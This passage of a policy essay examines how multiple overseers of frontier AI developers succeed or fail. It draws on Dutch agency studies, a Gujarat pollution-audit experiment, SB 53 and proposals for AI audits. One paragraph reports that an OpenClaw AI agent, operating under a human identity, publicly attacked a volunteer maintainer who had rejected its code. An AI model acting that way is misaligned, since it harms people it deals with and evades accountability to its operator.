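The third link is between employees and the authorities. Under SB 53, each large developer runs its own anonymous reporting channel. Olken's comment forms helped only when they bypassed the officials villagers were commenting on. That suggests strengthening a channel outside the company, like the one the AI Office opened in 2025, and protecting every employee and contractor who uses it, not only those responsible for assessing risk. The comparison is loose. The problem with the Indonesian forms was that village officials controlled who received them, whereas a developer's staff all know that a channel exists and are more likely to worry that the company can work out who wrote a report. An outside channel would reduce that risk, but in a small team a detailed report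 may still identify its author.

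## Evidence on how networks of overseers fail

Adding an overseer does not always make an organisation more accountable. The new overseer may contradict the old ones, leave its powers unused, or depend on the organisation it watches. Much of the evidence on these failures comes from Dutch public agencies, which have little in common with a company like OpenAI. But the best experiment was on private factories that hire their own auditors, as six American companies have promised to do by the end of 2026.

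### Conflicting demands

Bovens calls the difficulty of facing many forums at once the problem of many eyes. Each forum judges by its own standards, so an organisation may please one by displeasing another. Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, traces much of the conflict to the word itself, which people use in five senses:

- *transparency*: the organisation reveals what it did;
- *liability*: it faces consequences;
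- *controllability*: it does what its principal wants;
- *responsibility*: it follows the rules;
- *responsiveness*: it meets the needs of the people it serves.

A company that carries out its owners' every wish is controllable, but it might have to break a rule to do so.

Koppell's example is ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a nonprofit that has managed the internet's address directory since 1998. ICANN worked under an agreement with the US Department of Commerce, but internet users and the companies that sell addresses also expected it to answer to them. In 2000 it let users around the world elect five of its directors, and two years later it abolished those elections. Koppell says ICANN had "multiple accountabilities disorder", in which an organisation swings between the different senses of accountability and satisfies nobody. But one case cannot show that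 conflicting demands caused ICANN's troubles. It was a young body in charge of something that governments and companies were fighting over, so it might have drawn as much criticism if it had answered to only one overseer.

In an experiment, Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022), in *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, gave 270 Dutch regulators realistic descriptions of a decision at work, varying the number of forums and the conflict between them. Both affected how likely the regulators were to seek help and to procrastinate, but conflicting demands had the stronger effect. The regulators were responding to imagined situations, and a large company can share out the work in a way that one official can't. Still, the result suggests that a developer could cope with many of the nineteen kinds of forum on the map as long as their demands were compatible.

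A single forum can also make conflicting demands, and the European Commission may be an example. Its safety questions to developers covered both how they protect their models from theft and how much access they give outside evaluators. Every evaluator with access to a model is another person who could leak it. A developer could therefore use security as an excuse for a poor answer about access, unless the AI Office says what kind of secure access it would accept.

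Several overseers with the same rights can also fail because of collective action problems. Voorn, Genugten and Thiel (2019), in *Multiple principals, multiple problems*, describe these problems in organisations that have to balance the competing interests of several stakeholders. Each owner of a jointly owned company does all the work of its own monitoring but shares the benefit with the others, so each has a reason to leave the monitoring to somebody else. A later study of six Dutch companies owned by groups of municipalities, *Dealing with multiple principals in at arm's length organizations*, found such free-riding, but also owners duplicating one another's work.

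American state attorneys general are in a similar position. Dozens of them could subpoena OpenAI, and all benefit from what California finds. They share the cost through coalitions and coordinated suits, which probably makes free-riding less serious than among the Dutch municipalities.

An organisation may even welcome more forums. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* (Schillemans and Bovens, 2011) quotes the political scientist Robert Keohane's suspicion that it is cleverer to multiply the parties one answers to than to refuse to answer. OpenAI's spokesman responded to California's suit partly by pointing to the independent reports the company had published on the Hugging Face attack. The evaluators who wrote them had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, which is one of the things the state wants to know.

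### Many hands and the strike on Minab

Bovens also describes the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one seems responsible for it. He distinguishes four responses. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member equally, or each member for their own contribution. The last is the fairest, but it requires the forum to know what happened inside the organisation.

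In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled military system supplied by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so nobody outside it can say how much each of these contributed.

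Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, as The Next Web reported that month.

Both statements could be true, and the parents still wouldn't know who should answer for the deaths. An officer who approved the target could blame the intelligence, and an analyst could blame whoever ignored the warnings. Nobody can judge Amodei's point about human decisions without more detail, either. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average. Many teams work at once, so an individual decision may have taken much longer, but an adequate account would have to include how long people had and what they checked.

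Anthropic cannot give that account if it does not know how the military used its model. The Defense Department can give it because it chose the software, kept the target data and set the approval procedure. Holding the department as a whole to account would therefore be a sensible start, even if investigators later find individuals at fault.

American courts are unlikely to force anyone to disclose the facts. The law that lets people sue the federal government for injuries excludes claims arising from combat, and some courts have extended similar protection to contractors. That leaves Congress as the main forum. Its committees could demand the Pentagon's findings and call officers, Palantir and Anthropic to testify at the same hearing, which would make it harder for each to blame someone who is absent.

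*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that some arrangements of people, institutions and AI systems make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries. It draws on 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify 20 conditions that produce this result, and finds 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs AI agents. One OpenClaw agent publicly attacked a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its proposed code. The agent operated under a human identity and nobody could identify its operator, so the only visible actor was a program that no one could punish.

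"Impossible" is too strong, since they accept that accountability can become possible if the arrangement changes. A law requiring operators to register their agents would be one such change. Minab is also different because the people involved in the strike have names, employers and commanders. The public lacks an account because the department has not published one.

### Forums that leave their powers unused

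Thomas Schillemans and Madalina Busuioc argue in *Predicting Public Sector Accountability* (2015) that accountability failures often lie with the principal, although principal-agent theory encourages researchers to look for agents who hide things. Some public agencies volunteer more information than the law requires, while the ministries and committees that are supposed to question them show little interest. Schillemans and Busuioc call this forum drift. Papadopoulos uses the phrase "paper tigers" for forums, such as some parliaments, that have large formal powers but are unwilling or unable to use them.

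A forum that rarely uses its sanctions may still have influence. Schillemans and Bovens studied five large Dutch agencies, each of which the government had given a supervisory board in addition to the ministry. In some 90 interviews, managers and officials said that the boards were influential but struggled to provide convincing examples. The boards hardly ever used their formal sanctions, but those that could dismiss managers seemed to have more influence than those that could only advise. Managers may listen to a board's advice because they know it can dismiss them.

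The boards' loyalty was also a problem, according to the interviews. Ministers appointed the boards, but the boards usually sided with the agency in disputes with the ministry. "I am not here to help the minister", one member said. When a ministry insisted on a risky investment that a board opposed, the board gave its formal approval anyway.

Forum drift could do particular harm under California's SB 53, because only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce it. If he ignores a well-founded complaint that a developer broke its own safety framework, no one else can take the case to a judge. And if his office doesn't explain why it didn't act, outsiders can't tell whether the complaint was weak or neglected.

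The EU's rule that whistleblowers must get feedback suggests a modest remedy. California could ask its attorney general to publish brief reasons for closing a complaint under SB 53. That would take some staff time, and the reasons might have to leave out confidential evidence, but legislators could then ask about specific decisions.

### Whether closeness to an industry is capture

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic statement of the view that industries often control their regulators. A rule may be worth millions to each of a few companies and only a few dollars to each member of the public, so the companies put much more effort into influencing it. They can do this without bribery, because a regulator may rely on them for information, hope to work for them later, or come to share their view of what is reasonable.

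In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss object that people diagnose capture far too easily, because a decision that pleases an industry may also be right. They argue that to prove capture, a critic has to show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately brought this about.

State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how the two treat the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners seem to have been more lenient mainly because they gave more weight to the local economy, and partly because they had fewer resources. The paper found no evidence that they were lenient in the hope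 of getting jobs in banking.

A similar motive could affect California, which may hesitate to impose rules that would drive away AI companies and the jobs and taxes they bring. The state has shown no such hesitation so far in its suit against OpenAI. If it did become lenient, a ban on officials taking jobs at AI companies would do little to correct that. An overseer with no stake in the local economy, such as a federal agency or the European Commission, would help more.

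### The auditors of Gujarat

The clearest evidence on overseers who depend on the firms they oversee comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a court order has required the state's more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution, and report to the state's pollution regulator.

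In practice, factories could shop for a lenient auditor, despite rules that looked strict. An auditor could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports. Factories paid on average about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of proper measurements at most factories, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

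Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. Half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others got a system that differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
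3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

gap = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings,

and averaged the gaps over water and air pollutants. A gap of zero meant that the two readings matched. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee therefore stayed at 45,000, so better reporting did not require a bigger budget.

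Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory meeting the pollution standard. Many of these readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than implausibly low ones. The reform cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors in the reformed system reported pollution levels 50% to 70% higher than auditors in the old one did.

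Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the reformed one. This is strong evidence that the incentives corrupted the reports, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones would not have been enough.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the reformed system than at the others, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, including closure and cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit.

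The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors known for leniency would still win business without random assignment. The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so a permanent scheme would need another source.

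### What this means for audits of developers

The auditors that American developers have promised to hire under the White House Accord will start with the weakness that the Gujarat reform removed, because the developers will choose and pay them. They will not necessarily lie, since a large audit firm has a reputation to lose and an AI audit is more visible than a pollution report on a dye works. Duflo and colleagues note, however, that credit ratings have a similar problem. When two agencies rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors, their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

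*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design for AI audits. It proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and uses models internally, with access to confidential evidence. It defines four levels of assurance. The first roughly matches the best current practice. The second, which it recommends that the leading developers adopt soon, gives auditors more private information and relies less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

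To keep auditors independent, they propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one Congress set up for accounting firms after the Enron scandal. They say only that alternatives to the company paying its auditor need urgent study. Some contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, which gives them expertise and perhaps an interest in a larger market for audits.

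The Gujarat results suggest giving higher priority to how auditors are paid and assigned than to waiting periods and standard contracts, which resemble safeguards Gujarat already had on paper. Some of the four changes that worked there would be easier to apply to AI than others.

| Change in Gujarat | Equivalent for a frontier developer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | A public body assigns an auditor from an approved list | Few firms are qualified, and some may also work for rivals |
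| Fixed fee from a central fund | A levy on developers, perhaps in proportion to their computing power | Needs a law |
| Repeat readings | A second team re-examines a random sample of the same logs and tests | More people see confidential material |
| Pay for accuracy | A bonus when the second team confirms the findings | Honest experts may disagree about what a test shows |

The last row is the hardest because two competent teams can read the same transcript of an AI agent and disagree about whether it was trying to deceive anyone, whereas two laboratories can agree on the concentration of a pollutant in a water sample. A bonus for agreement might therefore lead auditors to report only what everybody will accept. Repeat checks would work better on simpler questions, such as whether the company ran the tests it described or left an incident out of its report.

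Honest audits also need somebody to act on them. Gujarat's factories cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down, but the Accord has no penalties. So an independent auditor would probably do more good in Europe, where the Commission can fine a developer, than under the Accord alone.

### Overlap as insurance

If every overseer can fail, it may be wise to have several. Engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts by adding backups, as in a nuclear power station. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that government could do the same, and Schillemans and Bovens apply the idea to accountability.

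Suppose that each of *n* overseers misses an incident with probability *m*, and that their failures are independent. Then

chance that all of them miss it = *mⁿ*.

Three overseers who each miss 60% of incidents would together miss only 0.6³, or about 22%. But the overseers of AI companies often rely on the same evidence. If a developer's own records omit 30% of incidents, no overseer who reads only those records can find them. The share that all three miss is then

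0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6³ ≈ 0.45.

Adding more readers of the same records cannot bring this below 30%. Hugging Face was an especially useful source because its security logs did not come from OpenAI. An overseer with its own evidence, even one with weak powers, is therefore more useful than another that reads the company's reports.

The Dutch research finds some of the expected benefits. *Redundant Accountability* (2010), a study of nine agencies, concludes that overlapping forums cost more but raise the chance that one of them will discover misconduct. In the five agencies Schillemans and Bovens studied, the boards' fees totalled about €100,000 a year, but the boards also took up the time of the agencies' busiest people. One ministry official said that a negative opinion from a board would be "a very serious signal".

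Overlapping forums can also ask different questions about the same event. Parliament had told the Dutch Forest Authority to run a nature reserve without human interference, and many cattle and wild horses died there in cold winters. Members of parliament wanted to know why the animals were dying. The authority's board accepted the policy and pressed the authority to explain the deaths better to the public. Both concerns were reasonable, and a single forum might have raised only one. Van de Sande, de Graaff and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Public Values Through Multiple Accountability*, found that several forums slowed a Dutch agency's decision on standards for emergency care but helped it deal with conflicting values.

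Overlap is useful if a second overseer finds things the first did not. Biologists use a simple method to estimate how many fish live in a lake from two separate catches, and it would work for incidents too. If one overseer finds *a* incidents, another independently finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same,

estimated total = *a* × *b* ÷ *c*.

If one overseer finds 30 incidents, another finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 50 (30 × 20 ÷ 12). The two have found 38 of these, so about 12 remain undiscovered. If both lists came from the developer's own reports, the estimate would be too low, because neither overseer could have found incidents the developer left out.

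Conflict would leave different evidence. Investigators could look for cases in which a developer could not obey one forum without disobeying another, and for decisions that stalled while it waited for the forums to agree. More paperwork alone would show only that oversight takes work. Schillemans and co-authors (2021) found that when agencies and their political masters disagreed about accountability, the agencies' chiefs put more effort into building outside support, and both sides exchanged more information. A developer that starts lobbying one regulator against another would be responding in the same way.

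New York's frontier law will make it possible to test this from 1 January 2027. Both New York and California require developers to report incidents, and a developer can comply with both laws by meeting New York's shorter deadline. If New York learns of incidents that California does not, the second forum will have proved worthwhile. The comparison will be rough, because the two laws define incidents differently and the companies' new auditors will start work at about the same time.
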